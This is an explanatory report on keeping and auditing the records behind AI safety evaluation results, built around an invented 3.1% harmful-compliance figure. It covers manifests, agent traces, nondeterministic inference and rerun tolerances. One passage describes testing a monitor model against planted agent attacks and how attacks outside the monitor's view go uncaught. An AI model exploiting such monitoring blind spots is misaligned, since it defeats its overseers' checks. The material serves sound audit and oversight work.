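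Every entry includes the time, the person or program responsible, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so that an auditor can put events from different systems in order. For example, if the grader's scores were ready at 15:30 and the evaluation lead approved excluding the 40 calls at 16:10, the lead may have known that the exclusion would improve the result. An approval before 15:30 would remove that suspicion.

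Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to show what changed and who authorised it over a model's whole life. It is too coarse for a single measurement, because an entry with an evaluation's results can't replace 1,000 transcripts. They built a small working software library and applied the design to two invented cases, a bank's mortgage assistant and a hospital's note-writing tool. This makes the design look practical, but it isn't evidence that busy staff would write honest or useful reasons for their decisions.

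The record must also include later changes. If the developer finds in May that it graded three replies wrongly in March, it should keep the original scores and add the new ones, with the date and the reason for the change. If it overwrites the file, an auditor who recomputes the published rate will get a different number and may mistake an honest correction for a misstatement.

Notes made at the time are better evidence than later accounts because whoever writes a later account already knows the result. An employee who has to explain in October why the team dropped 40 calls in March knows that the figure came out at 3.1%, that the company published it, and that an auditor is asking. Even an honest employee will tend to remember a good reason, whether or not it was the real one. The score can't have influenced a note written before grading.

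Some facts also disappear unless someone records them on the day. No one can recall which version of the serving software answered a call at 14:07, and the provider may not have kept that information. In Ojewale and colleagues' bank example, a customer who followed an assistant's advice complains months after the bank introduced it, and investigators need to know which model version, prompts and approvals were in force. Ojewale and colleagues point out that companies often scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Later accounts can still explain an abbreviation or an odd entry, but the developer should date them as later accounts and keep them apart from the original notes.

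### A manifest for the 3.1% figure

A *manifest* lists every artifact behind a result, with its version and digest. It doesn't contain the files, only enough to find them and recognise them. For the running example, with invented details and shortened digests, it could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and decision | "The product complies with under 5% of harmful requests"; release decision of 16 March | a41c… |
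| Protocol | Version 1.2, dated 2 March | 07be… |
| Model | Checkpoint saved on 27 February | c93d… |
| Prompt and safeguards | System prompt version 8; input filter on, version 3.4 | 5f20… |
| Task set | Harmful requests, version 2.1; 1,000 requests, none used for tuning | e8a6… |
| Scaffold | Commit 5d1e07; list of software packages | 31f9… |
| Environment | No tools, no network access | 6c02… |
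| Sampling | Temperature 1.0; limit of 4,000 tokens; one attempt, no retries | b7d4… |
| Transcripts | Final run of 9 March; 960 replies and 40 errors | 92ea… |
| Grader | Grading model and version; instructions version 3; 960 raw outputs; 100 human checks | 4d8b… |
| Exclusions | 40 calls: 12 timeouts, 28 filter blocks; rule in section 4 of the protocol | f015… |
| Calculation | Score file and script; 30 / 960 = 3.1% | 8ac7… |
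| Approvals and changes | Exclusions approved on 10 March, grading on 11 March; no later changes | 2e6f… |
| Other runs | Two debugging runs of 20 requests; one development run on a separate set | d35a… |

The manifest fits on a page, and an auditor can use it to plan the work before opening any files. According to the manifest, the development run used other requests, which answers the question about tuning, and someone approved the exclusions a day before grading began. The auditor still has to check both entries against the files, since a developer can write anything in a table. The last row is the hardest to check, because the listed files would not reveal a run that the developer left off the list.

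### What Inspect records

Evaluation software can produce much of this record automatically. The Network recommends established frameworks such as Inspect, UK AISI's software, because they query models, handle errors and log results in a standard way. An Inspect log contains the model's inputs, outputs and scores, so an auditor can rescore a test from it. In the running example, the log would supply most of the transcripts row and much of what the auditor needs for the grader and the calculation.

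Software can log only what passes through it, though. When Inspect tests a model over a provider's interface, it only exchanges text with a named model. It can't calculate a digest of the weights without access to them, and it can't detect a change in the provider's serving software unless the provider discloses it. The log also lacks the release limit, the reason for choosing this task set and the approval of the exclusions unless someone writes them down, because staff settled these in meetings and messages. If an analyst copied the scores into a spreadsheet and removed 40 rows there, the log would show 1,000 attempts and the report would show 960.

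The Network asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, commit hash and all relevant settings along with the logs, and warns that people may not be able to interpret the logs without this information. The record should also include the version of the evaluation software, because an auditor who knows which version of Inspect wrote a log can check whether the bug that altered logged messages could have affected it.

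### What agent evaluations add

Agents leave much more to record than chatbots do. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, lists what an agent run uses or produces. Besides instructions and final responses, the list includes search queries, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory reads and writes, observations of the environment, and messages between agents.

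Tool results help show whether an agent sent a phishing message or only claimed to, but they can mislead. A mail tool can return "accepted" and the mail server can then reject the message. To establish what happened, the auditor also needs a record of the state outside the agent, in this case the contents of the test mailbox before and after the run. If an agent edits files or a database, the auditor needs copies of them from before and after the run.

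If several agents share a task, the record has to show what each of them knew. Suppose one agent plans a phishing campaign and asks a second agent to "write a friendly reminder about resetting passwords". The second agent's transcript contains an innocent request and a polite email, so a grader who reads only that transcript will mark it as safe. The harmful instruction is in the first agent's transcript, and the message between the agents is the evidence linking the two transcripts.

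Wang and colleagues also distinguish what influenced an agent's action from the evidence that supports it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. For example, the agent might send the phishing message because its memory still holds a note from an earlier task that the user is an authorised security tester. A grader who can't see the memory contents would think the agent had complied with a bare request. If the record includes them, the developer can see that it failed to clear the memory between tasks and that the attempt didn't measure what it was meant to.

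Other evaluations test a monitoring system, often a second model that reads an agent's activity and flags suspicious steps. Suppose the monitor caught 45 of 50 planted attacks. An auditor who reads the agents' full transcripts might find the other five attacks obvious and conclude that the monitor is poor. But if the software passed only the last 20 steps of each run to the monitor, and those five attacks happened earlier, the monitor could not have caught them. The developer would then need to fix the software rather than the monitor. So the record should include the monitor's instructions, the exact text it received before each verdict, and its raw outputs.

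Records this detailed can be huge and may contain private data. For systems in everyday use, Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping digests and redacted summaries in the main trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access rules. The same arrangement would suit agent evaluations, provided that the developer keeps the fuller logs. Auditors can use a digest to confirm that they have the right transcript, but they need the transcript itself to regrade it.

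Practice seems to lag well behind. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the whole chain from an agent's inputs to its result. They may have missed one that does, because they chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points and no second person independently checked their coding.

### What published guidance asks for

The Network, ISED and OpenAI all want evaluators to state what the test was for, which model they tested and which settings they used. They differ more on the evidence for the result, partly because the Network mostly advises evaluators on what to keep, while ISED and OpenAI are concerned with what evaluators should tell others.

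| | The Network | ISED | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and setup | Version, provider, code commit, all relevant settings | Version, settings, system and user prompts | Model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, safeguards |
| Transcripts | Keep full logs | No request to keep or publish them | No general request; gives some evaluators reasoning traces |
| Grading | Grader's logs and scoring settings | Grader's prompt and version, or human instructions; extent of human checks | Scoring method, for comparisons between models |
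| Abandoned attempts | Settings tried and dropped; purpose of each run | Not covered | Number of attempts and retries allowed |
| Disputed results | Problems found and how the evaluator dealt with them | Possible sources of error | Successes disqualified, with reasons |
| Conflicts of interest | Not covered | Relationship with the developer | Not covered |

None of the three recommends recording a digest of the checkpoint or the name of the person who approved an exclusion. An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still leave an auditor unable to prove which weights produced the 3.1% or to establish whether the person who dropped the failed calls had seen the scores. The Network also does not say which items evaluators with little money should keep first. A sensible order would start with the records nobody can recreate, which are the transcripts, error codes, raw grader outputs and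 dated decisions. For a test of 1,000 short requests, these are small text files, so cost hardly justifies losing them, though it might for long agent runs.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, reports that the draft advises evaluators to document what they are measuring and how they will use the results, and that it treats internet access during a test as an especially important choice. The Network says that its own guidance builds on this draft. In November NIST asked for comments on another draft document, *Towards Best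 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, a type of study that the Network had left out.

The main disagreement is about disclosure. ISED wants evaluators to share as much as possible by default, but says they may need to withhold datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. Even then, it asks them to explain how they built and checked the dataset, and perhaps to give made-up examples. It also varies the level of detail by audience: the public gets the least, trusted bodies such as governments may get more, and the model's developer may need the full findings to fix the weaknesses.

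OpenAI's list of what reports should include is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", a much wider exception than ISED's. A company could use "confidentiality" to withhold a system prompt, a scaffold or an embarrassing error rate, and OpenAI doesn't say who should see the withheld details instead. In practice, OpenAI already trusts some outsiders, since it gives METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces that the public can't see. ISED's version is better for audit because it handles secrecy by limiting who may see a record, while a blanket exception leaves an auditor with no more than the public has.

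Keeping test questions secret has benefits, but it also limits who can check a score. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI (the new name for the NIST centre behind AI 800-2). A Scale executive told the outlet that they had held the data back so that models could not have seen the questions before. Readers of a DualChem score therefore can't examine the questions and have to rely on someone who can. ISED notes that evaluators still disagree about how much of a test set to withhold, and that holding back a small part may not help much, because developers can generate similar training questions from the public part.

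The developer could publish the claim, the counts, the exclusion rule, the error codes and the grading instructions for the 3.1% figure without helping anyone misuse the model. But some of the 30 compliant replies may contain working instructions for a poison or a phishing attack. An auditor has to read all 30 to check the grading, and the developer has good reason to show them to almost nobody else.

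## Why a rerun gives a different number

An auditor who has every item in the manifest, reruns the 1,000 requests and uses the original grader will probably still not get exactly 3.1%. The model might comply 26 times, or 35. Before treating the difference as a discrepancy, the auditor needs to know how much the count varies between correctly run repeats.

### Random draws

The manifest sets the temperature to 1.0, so a request that the model complies with on one attempt in ten will count towards the 30 in some runs and not in others.

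In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often models respond differently when given the same harmful prompt again. He put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label every reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 13% and 24% of the prompts received different labels under different seeds, depending on the model. The grading rule also affected the result. Over all temperatures, 25% of prompts changed label at least once, but only 11% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

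The instability was concentrated in certain topics. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 attempts had the same label, while none of the self-harm requests were that unstable.

A rerun with the original seed should repeat the original random draws if the software ties the random numbers to the request. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoRun* that a server moves requests between slots, and a request that changes slot must still receive the same random number. For the rerun to choose the same tokens, the model's scores for the possible next tokens must also be almost exactly the same as before, which is often not the case.

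### Rounding and server load

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up.

A language model performs a huge number of such sums for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, argues against a common explanation for varying output, that a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many cores and adds the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

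The order of addition changes with the size of the batch, which is the group of users' requests that a server processes together. The GPU's programs, called *kernels*, divide the work differently for large and small batches. To add four numbers in a small batch, a kernel may use two cores and calculate (a + b) + (c + d). In a larger batch, it may give all four numbers to one core, which calculates ((a + b) + c) + d. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a reply can depend slightly on how many other people are using the model.

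A rerun can give different output even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

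These flips are rare for any one token. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that changing the batch size flipped 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, depending on the model and the task, counting only positions before the two replies diverged. At 0.5%, about one token in 200 flips, so many longer replies will contain at least one flip. After a flip, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found that most replies then disagreed again almost immediately.

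Most differences in wording between runs don't affect a compliance rate, because two refusals can use different words and still both count as refusals. In Larsen's runs at temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical replies under all five seeds for only 18% of prompts, but the labels changed for only 9%. An auditor who required identical text would have rejected most of the replies in an honest rerun of that model.

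### What a seed cannot fix

Different hardware or software also changes the rounding. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in replies when the number or version of GPUs changes. The effect is largest in reasoning models, because a small difference early in their long working can change the rest. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares programs for running models by finding the first token at which each one's output differs from that of a reference program. For one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that switching programs caused deviations about as large as those from deliberately storing the model's working memory at lower precision.

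If a provider silently updates the model behind a product name, fixing the seed will neither correct for the change nor reveal it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs that were statistically incompatible with the developer's reference weights.

Results vary more in agent tests than in tests of single replies because each action affects the next, and the tools and websites may have changed since the original run. Scores can vary widely even without such changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that across 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

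Using a model as the grader adds variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, graded the same stored transcripts three times. The success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6. Across three complete reruns, the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70, so the grader may account for much of the variation between runs. However, three runs are very few for this comparison, and GPT-5.4 ran with different settings in the two experiments.

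In Larsen's study, Qwen gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, yet for 9 of those prompts the grader did not give all five the same label. Replacing the grader had a much larger effect, which repeating the test would not average out. Of the same 35,005 replies, one grader marked 1,955 (5.6%) as full compliance and another marked 2,915 (8.3%).

| Source of variation | Does a fixed seed remove it? | What else helps |
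|---|---|---|
| Random draw of tokens | Yes, if the model's scores stay the same | Averaging over many attempts |
| Batch size and server load | No | Software that keeps the order of additions fixed |
| Hardware, kernels and serving software | No | The original hardware and software versions |
| Silent model update | No | Checking the checkpoint's digest |
| Changed tools or websites | No | A stored copy of the environment |
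| Grader that is a model | Only the grader's own random draws, and only if the grader has a seed | The same grader version; repeated grading |

### Making inference repeatable

Thinking Machines' remedy is a set of *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. The kernels are slower because they can't always divide up a computation in the fastest way. A job that took 26 seconds with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, took 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after one improvement.

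vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues measured a steep cost in SGLang. A server handling 11 requests dropped from 931 to 415 tokens per second when just one of them needed repeatable output, because all 11 had to go through the slower kernels. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with vLLM's mode.

Several groups have looked for faster methods. Gond and colleagues generate text with the fast kernels, recheck it in fixed-size blocks, and return to the last matching token if the check finds a mismatch. *MarginGate* proposes rechecking only the tokens at risk of a flip. Zhao and colleagues add dummy entries to each batch to keep its size constant during generation, which made their system 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant mode. *EigenAI* (2026), which describes a company's own system, claims to increase latency by only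 about 1.8% on fixed hardware. Even a fourfold slowdown should be acceptable for 1,000 short requests, so speed is a poor reason for a developer to avoid a deterministic mode in a test like the one behind the 3.1%, though it is a better reason in long agent runs.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these modes really are deterministic by varying the batch size, how the software split up prompts, whether it read or generated a stretch of text, and whether it reused stored results. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four vLLM and SGLang configurations failed some comparisons in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 batch-size comparisons and in none of the 90 that varied how the prompt was split.

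Qin and colleagues compared the raw scores bit by bit, so many of these mismatches would not have changed any tokens. Their system, which has a formal proof behind it, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang. Zhao and colleagues checked their system on only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens per reply. The probabilities of the chosen tokens also matched exactly, which is reassuring, but such short replies could miss a later divergence like the one in the Feynman answers, which began at token 103. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee also no longer holds if the hardware, kernel versions, number format or division of the model among GPUs changes.

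If the developer ran the original test in a deterministic mode that works for its model, and recorded the seed and the exact hardware and software, a rerun should return the same 960 replies. Any difference would then need an explanation. If the developer used an ordinary mode, a rerun in deterministic mode will give a repeatable number, but it may not match the developer's. A repeatable number is not more accurate, because it still rests on one draw per request, and another seed could give a different, equally valid count.

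When an exact match is impossible, a verifier can still check stored replies against the model statistically. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far a run is from an idealised run at full precision. Rounding errors should produce small, predictable distances, while a substituted or heavily compressed model should produce larger ones. The token check by Karvonen and colleagues sets its threshold from honest runs, which can cover several kinds of acceptable hardware. Accepting more variety lets more deviations go undetected. With two types of GPU in the honest group, the basic check on one model still caught coarse compression but could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

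Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of the model's internal values, which the developer would have to save during the original run. These fingerprints revealed coarse compression within two tokens. They don't protect against forged transcripts, because anyone with the model can run invented text through it and save the matching fingerprints.

### A tolerance for the 3.1%

Statistical checks like these test individual replies. To compare the two compliance rates, the auditor needs a tolerance, which is the largest gap between them that chance could reasonably explain.

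The simplest calculation treats each of the 960 replies as the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "compliance" with probability p = 30/960. The standard error, a measure of how far one run's rate typically falls from the long-run average, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.03125 × 0.96875 / 960) ≈ 0.0056, or 0.56 percentage points.

Both runs have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 × 0.56 ≈ 0.79 points. About 95% of differences should fall within 1.96 times that, or 1.6 points. The auditor would accept a rerun with between 16 and 44 compliant replies.

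This range is too wide for a rerun, which uses the same requests. The coin-toss formula includes the variation that comes from which requests the developer happened to write. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to a fixed question. A rerun has only prediction noise. The full 1.6 points would be right for comparing the developer's test with one that used 960 new requests of the same kind.

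To calculate it, let pᵢ be the probability that the model complies with request i. One attempt at that request adds 0 or 1 to the count, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the attempts are independent, the variances add up. The rate is the count divided by n, so its variance is

(1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

This equals the coin-toss variance, p(1 − p)/n, only if every request has the same probability. Otherwise it is smaller, by the variance of the pᵢ divided by n. Here are three sets of 960 requests that all produce 30 compliant replies on average:

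| How the model responds | Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) | Standard error of one run | 95% tolerance between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with every request 3.1% of the time | 29.1 | 0.56 points | 1.6 points |
| Always complies with 10, complies with 40 half the time, never with 910 | 10 | 0.33 points | 0.9 points |
| Always complies with 30, never with 930 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larsen's contrast between copyright and self-harm requests suggests that real task sets are closer to the second row than the first, though he tested only small models. The original records aren't enough to determine which row is closest, because with one attempt per request, all three sets could produce the same file of 30 ones and 930 zeros.

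The auditor therefore needs repeated attempts. If the auditor sends each request to the checkpoint twice and D requests get a different label the second time, D/2 estimates the sum in the formula, because a request with probability pᵢ gets two different labels with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The tolerance between two runs is then 1.96 × √D replies. For the second set in the table, D would be about 20, which gives a tolerance of 8.8 replies, or 0.9 points. If the grader labels each attempt afresh, D also includes the grader's noise, which the tolerance should cover.

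More attempts give a steadier estimate if the auditor works from the individual requests. Running the whole test several times and looking only at how much the totals vary discards most of the information. In a simulated example by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

Averaging several reruns also narrows the tolerance. In the second set, it falls from 0.9 points with one rerun to 0.7 with five, but it can't fall below about 0.65 because the original figure still comes from a single run. This limit is a bigger problem for agent tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that reliably detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine runs of each, and a one-point difference takes 36. If the developer ran its agent only once, an auditor can't make up for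 that later.

The two rates must also cover the same requests and use the same grader. Some of the 12 calls that timed out may return replies in the rerun, and the auditor should leave these out of the comparison. In the earlier example, the rerun with a second grader was 1.4 points above the original figure, which would fail a tolerance of 0.9 points. The rerun differs from the second grader's rate for the old replies by only 0.6 points, which passes.

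### How to read a match or a mismatch

A rerun that matches the reported figure does not prove that the figure was honest. Suppose the developer's test found 38 compliant replies, or 4.0%, but the developer reported 30. If reruns also average 38, nearly all of them will fall within 1.6 percentage points of the false figure, and a little over half will fall within 0.9 points. An auditor who recomputed the rate from the stored scores would find the change, unless the developer had altered those too. A rerun could also match if the developer had reported the lowest of several runs.

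The auditor can learn more by comparing the labels request by request. Suppose an employee invented the results and marked 30 requests at random as compliant. The total would match a rerun of the second set in the table, but the labels would differ on nearly 60 requests instead of the expected 20. This check would be less effective against an employee who knew which requests the model was likely to comply with and chose the 30 from those.

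A mismatch doesn't prove that the figure was false. With a 95% tolerance, one honest rerun in 20 will fall outside it by chance. An auditor who checks 20 independent, honest figures has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The tolerance also assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't allow for a changed filter or a server bug that affects many requests at once. The auditor should look at which labels changed. If all the extra compliant replies are about phishing, a changed filter or system prompt is a likely cause. If they are scattered among borderline requests, chance is more plausible.

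Running the test again will help if the first rerun gave an unusually high count. But if the original run gave an unusually low count, the reruns will keep coming out higher, and an honest developer will look worse each time. The auditor then has to check the recorded checkpoint digest, the settings and the stored transcripts.

The auditor must therefore set the tolerance before the rerun. If the rerun finds 41 compliant replies, or 4.3%, the gap of 1.1 points passes under the coin-toss formula but fails under the narrower tolerance. An auditor who wants to keep the client, or one who is hostile to it, could then pick the tolerance that gives the result they want. Before anyone sees a result, the auditor should write down the formula, the number of attempts, the requests to compare, the grader, and what will happen if the figure fails. If the formula uses D, the tolerance is calculated from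 the repeated attempts, so nobody has to choose it.

The plan should also state which hardware and software count as equivalent, which can be a matter of judgement. Karvonen and colleagues left one program out of their main group of honest runs because it deviated too much, and reported its results separately. That was reasonable, but an auditor who made a similar choice after seeing a developer's score could use it to clear or condemn the developer.

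## How to test whether a record is sufficient

A developer could fill in all fourteen rows of the manifest for the 3.1% figure, and an auditor might still be unable to work out how the developer reached it. The grading instructions may contain an unexplained abbreviation, or the score file may have an ambiguous column. Staff who wrote the record rarely notice such gaps because they already know what these mean. Financial auditors therefore judge a record by whether a stranger can follow it.

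### The experienced-auditor test

The test comes from ISA 230, the international standard on the files auditors keep about their own work. The Irish audit regulator's edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023), requires the file to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand the procedures carried out, the evidence and results they produced, and the conclusions and significant judgements reached.

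"Experienced" means that the reader has practical audit experience and a reasonable understanding of audit processes, the relevant rules, and the client's business and industry. The reader is not expected to know this particular audit. For the 3.1%, the equivalent would be someone who has run tests on language models but had no part in the test that produced it. The record needs to state what temperature was used, but it doesn't need to explain what a temperature setting is.

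The US equivalent, the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, has almost the same test and adds that the reader must be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The PCAOB said in 2004 that it adapted the test from government auditing, where outside auditors had long reviewed audits they took no part in. Some commenters wanted to define the experienced auditor as a partner with many years in the job. The board instead defined it as someone who understands auditing and has studied the client's industry. The board's definition is also better for AI, because most reviewers couldn't use a record that only the most senior researchers can follow.

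Both standards limit how far auditors can rely on spoken explanations. Under ISA 230, a spoken explanation may clarify the file but cannot by itself support the work. The PCAOB first proposed a rebuttable presumption that undocumented work had not been done, but dropped it after commenters worried about its effect in court. Its standard still requires an auditor with a gap in the file to produce other persuasive evidence, and a spoken explanation alone is not enough.

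Reviewers sometimes accept a spoken assurance when the record is insufficient. Goldman, Landes and Mayes, three US accountants, describe a peer reviewer who found no evidence in a firm's file that it had performed a required step. The reviewer talked to the firm and accepted its word that the team had complied.

These standards cover the auditor's own file, not the client's accounts, so they apply to an AI developer only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close because the developer also ran a test and drew a conclusion from it. However, ISA 230 lets auditors leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. A developer should not extend that exemption to test runs, because an abandoned run with a compliance rate of 5.2% is evidence about the model. AS 1215 has a more suitable rule, which requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusion.

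### The rebuild drill

A developer can turn the experienced-auditor test into a drill by giving the file to an outsider, who tries to rebuild the figure from it alone. The outsider writes down every question they need to ask, and each one counts as a gap in the record, even if staff could answer it immediately.

The outsider should know the claim but not the result, so someone first removes the 3.1% and the counts behind it from the summary documents. Otherwise the outsider could try one exclusion rule after another until the answer came out right. The outsider then commits to a figure, or states that the file does not determine one, before seeing what the developer published. Only after that do staff answer the questions, and the outsider tries again. A drill on the 3.1% might produce this log:

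| Question | What the file lacks | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does "partial" in the score file count as compliance? | The rule for turning labels into a count | With ten partial replies, the rate is either 3.1% or 4.2% |
| What does error code E4 mean? | A key to the error codes | The outsider cannot rule out 7.0% |
| Which version of the instructions did the grader receive? | The version number in the grader's log | Rescoring may apply the wrong rule |
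| When did "K.M." approve the exclusions? | The time of approval | None on the figure, but K.M. may have seen the scores |

The developer can close some of these gaps immediately, for example by writing a key to the error codes, but it cannot recreate raw grader output that nobody saved. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) gives categories that would suit a log of these gaps. They separate partly recoverable evidence from evidence that the system never stored, with the technical reason, and they mark cases where two records conflict. An outsider should label conflicts differently from missing files, because two score files with different totals may point to an unreported run.

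Research suggests that readers depend heavily on authors' help to reproduce machine learning papers. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to implement 255 papers without looking at their authors' code. He left out papers by colleagues, advisers and close friends because knowing how an author writes and works could have helped him. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, and success was strongly associated with whether an author replied to his questions. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites success rates of 85% when authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, so the replies may not account for the whole difference. Still, an auditor who arrives years after a test may also be unable to get answers from the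 people who ran it.

A record needs explanation as well as code and data. *NLP Reproducibility For All* (2023) considered 24 language-processing papers and, using their published code and data, could accurately reproduce results from only three. Common causes of failure included incomplete documentation, long training times and incompatible software. Many of those attempts involved training a model, so recomputing the 3.1% should be far easier.

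*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which compares the safety of several models, states that its stored settings, transcripts, verdicts and scores are enough to regenerate every reported result. An outsider with the repository could test that claim in a drill.

### Scoring the record instead

A drill takes a skilled person's time, so several researchers have proposed scores that a developer could calculate for every record. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes such scores for AI agents. *Action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and *record fidelity* is the share of required fields that the record keeps for each recorded action. If an agent made 50 tool calls and the log lists 48, coverage is 96%. If a reviewer needs each tool's name, the time, the arguments and the result, but the log holds only the name and the time, fidelity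 is 50%. Such a log would show that the agent used the mail tool, but not what it sent or whether the message went out.

Nian and colleagues also ask whether a reviewer can tell from the record if the agent followed a given rule, such as one requiring approval before a tool is used. The reviewer can answer that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the question is undecidable from the record. The third answer applies whenever the record format lacks a field that the rule depends on. If a developer's software never stores approval times, a reviewer cannot determine whether staff approved any exclusion before grading, however many events the software logs.

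Their definition of an auditable system requires every main measure to pass its own threshold, so a rich log of actions cannot make up for missing approvals. They give no guidance on where to set the thresholds and have not yet used all their measures in a complete audit of one system. They also note that their measure of stage coverage cannot distinguish a stage of a run that never happened from one that nobody recorded. A blank entry for retries in the running example would be ambiguous in the same way, so the manifest includes an explicit "no retries" entry.

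In one of their experiments, a program that checked each tool call before it ran and stored a signed record of it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The researchers were testing their own program, but a delay that small would hardly be noticeable next to the seconds a model takes to reply.

### Averages and minimums

In July 2026, Solozobov, in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), proposed a score for the claims that people base on agent tests. It covers eight properties of a recorded decision, including the actions the agent took, the permissions it had, the policy in force and who was responsible. Each property has a fixed list of required evidence. For permissions, the list is the requested action, the decision on it, the rule applied and the person or system whose authority the agent used. The score for property *p* is

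r(p) = required items present and linked to the decision / all required items.

A record with three of the four permission items scores 0.75. Solozobov's headline score is the lowest r(p) among the properties that the claim depends on.

An average would hide the failures that matter most. Suppose the record of an agent test has complete evidence for seven properties and none for the eighth, the agent's actions. The average is 7/8 = 0.875, which looks like a good record with a small gap. But nobody could tell from the record whether the agent sent the phishing message, so nobody could rebuild a claim about how often it does. The minimum is 0, which reflects this failure. Solozobov's maturity model, from two months earlier, could hide such a failure because it used a weighted average over seven properties.

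The minimum doesn't fully solve the problem, because each property's score is still a proportion. The four required items for actions are the tool, its arguments, the result, and the change it made. A record with only the tool and its arguments scores 0.5, but it lacks the two items that would show whether the message left the mailbox. Nian and colleagues' "undecidable" label handles this case better, because it depends on whether the record answers a particular question.

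### What happened when Solozobov scored some records

Solozobov released software that applies a simpler version of the scheme. It makes twelve checks on a record, gives each 1 for present, 0.5 for partial or 0 for missing, and averages them. He ran it on four existing records:

| Record | Origin | Score | Gaps that held back the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session of a coding agent | Real, public | 0.458 | Task scope, exact model version, identity of the grader, replay evidence |
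| Web research task with a grade | Real, public | 0.458 | Task scope, exact model version, raw messages and tool calls, replay evidence |
| Inspect log of a stand-in model | Real log, supplied with the software | 0.667 | Exact model version, replay evidence |
| Example in the style of an Inspect log | Synthetic | 0.833 | Replay evidence |

The software rated the first two records "insufficient" and the other two "conditional". None reached the top rating, "sufficient for named decision".

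These scores are averages, and Solozobov did not calculate the minimum he recommends. The lowest score among the twelve checks would be 0 for each of the three real records and 0.5 for the synthetic one. The averages are also slightly too high, because two of the checks cover information that did not come from the record. The person running the software supplies the purpose of the test, and the software adds a statement of remaining uncertainty. Without those two checks, the coding session would score 0.35.

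Replay here means running a recorded decision again with something changed, such as a permission the agent did not originally have. This could show whether a good result depended on that permission. None of the records met the preconditions for replay. For example, all three real ones named a model without specifying its exact version. The software checks only some of the preconditions in Solozobov's design, so a record that passed might still be impossible to replay.

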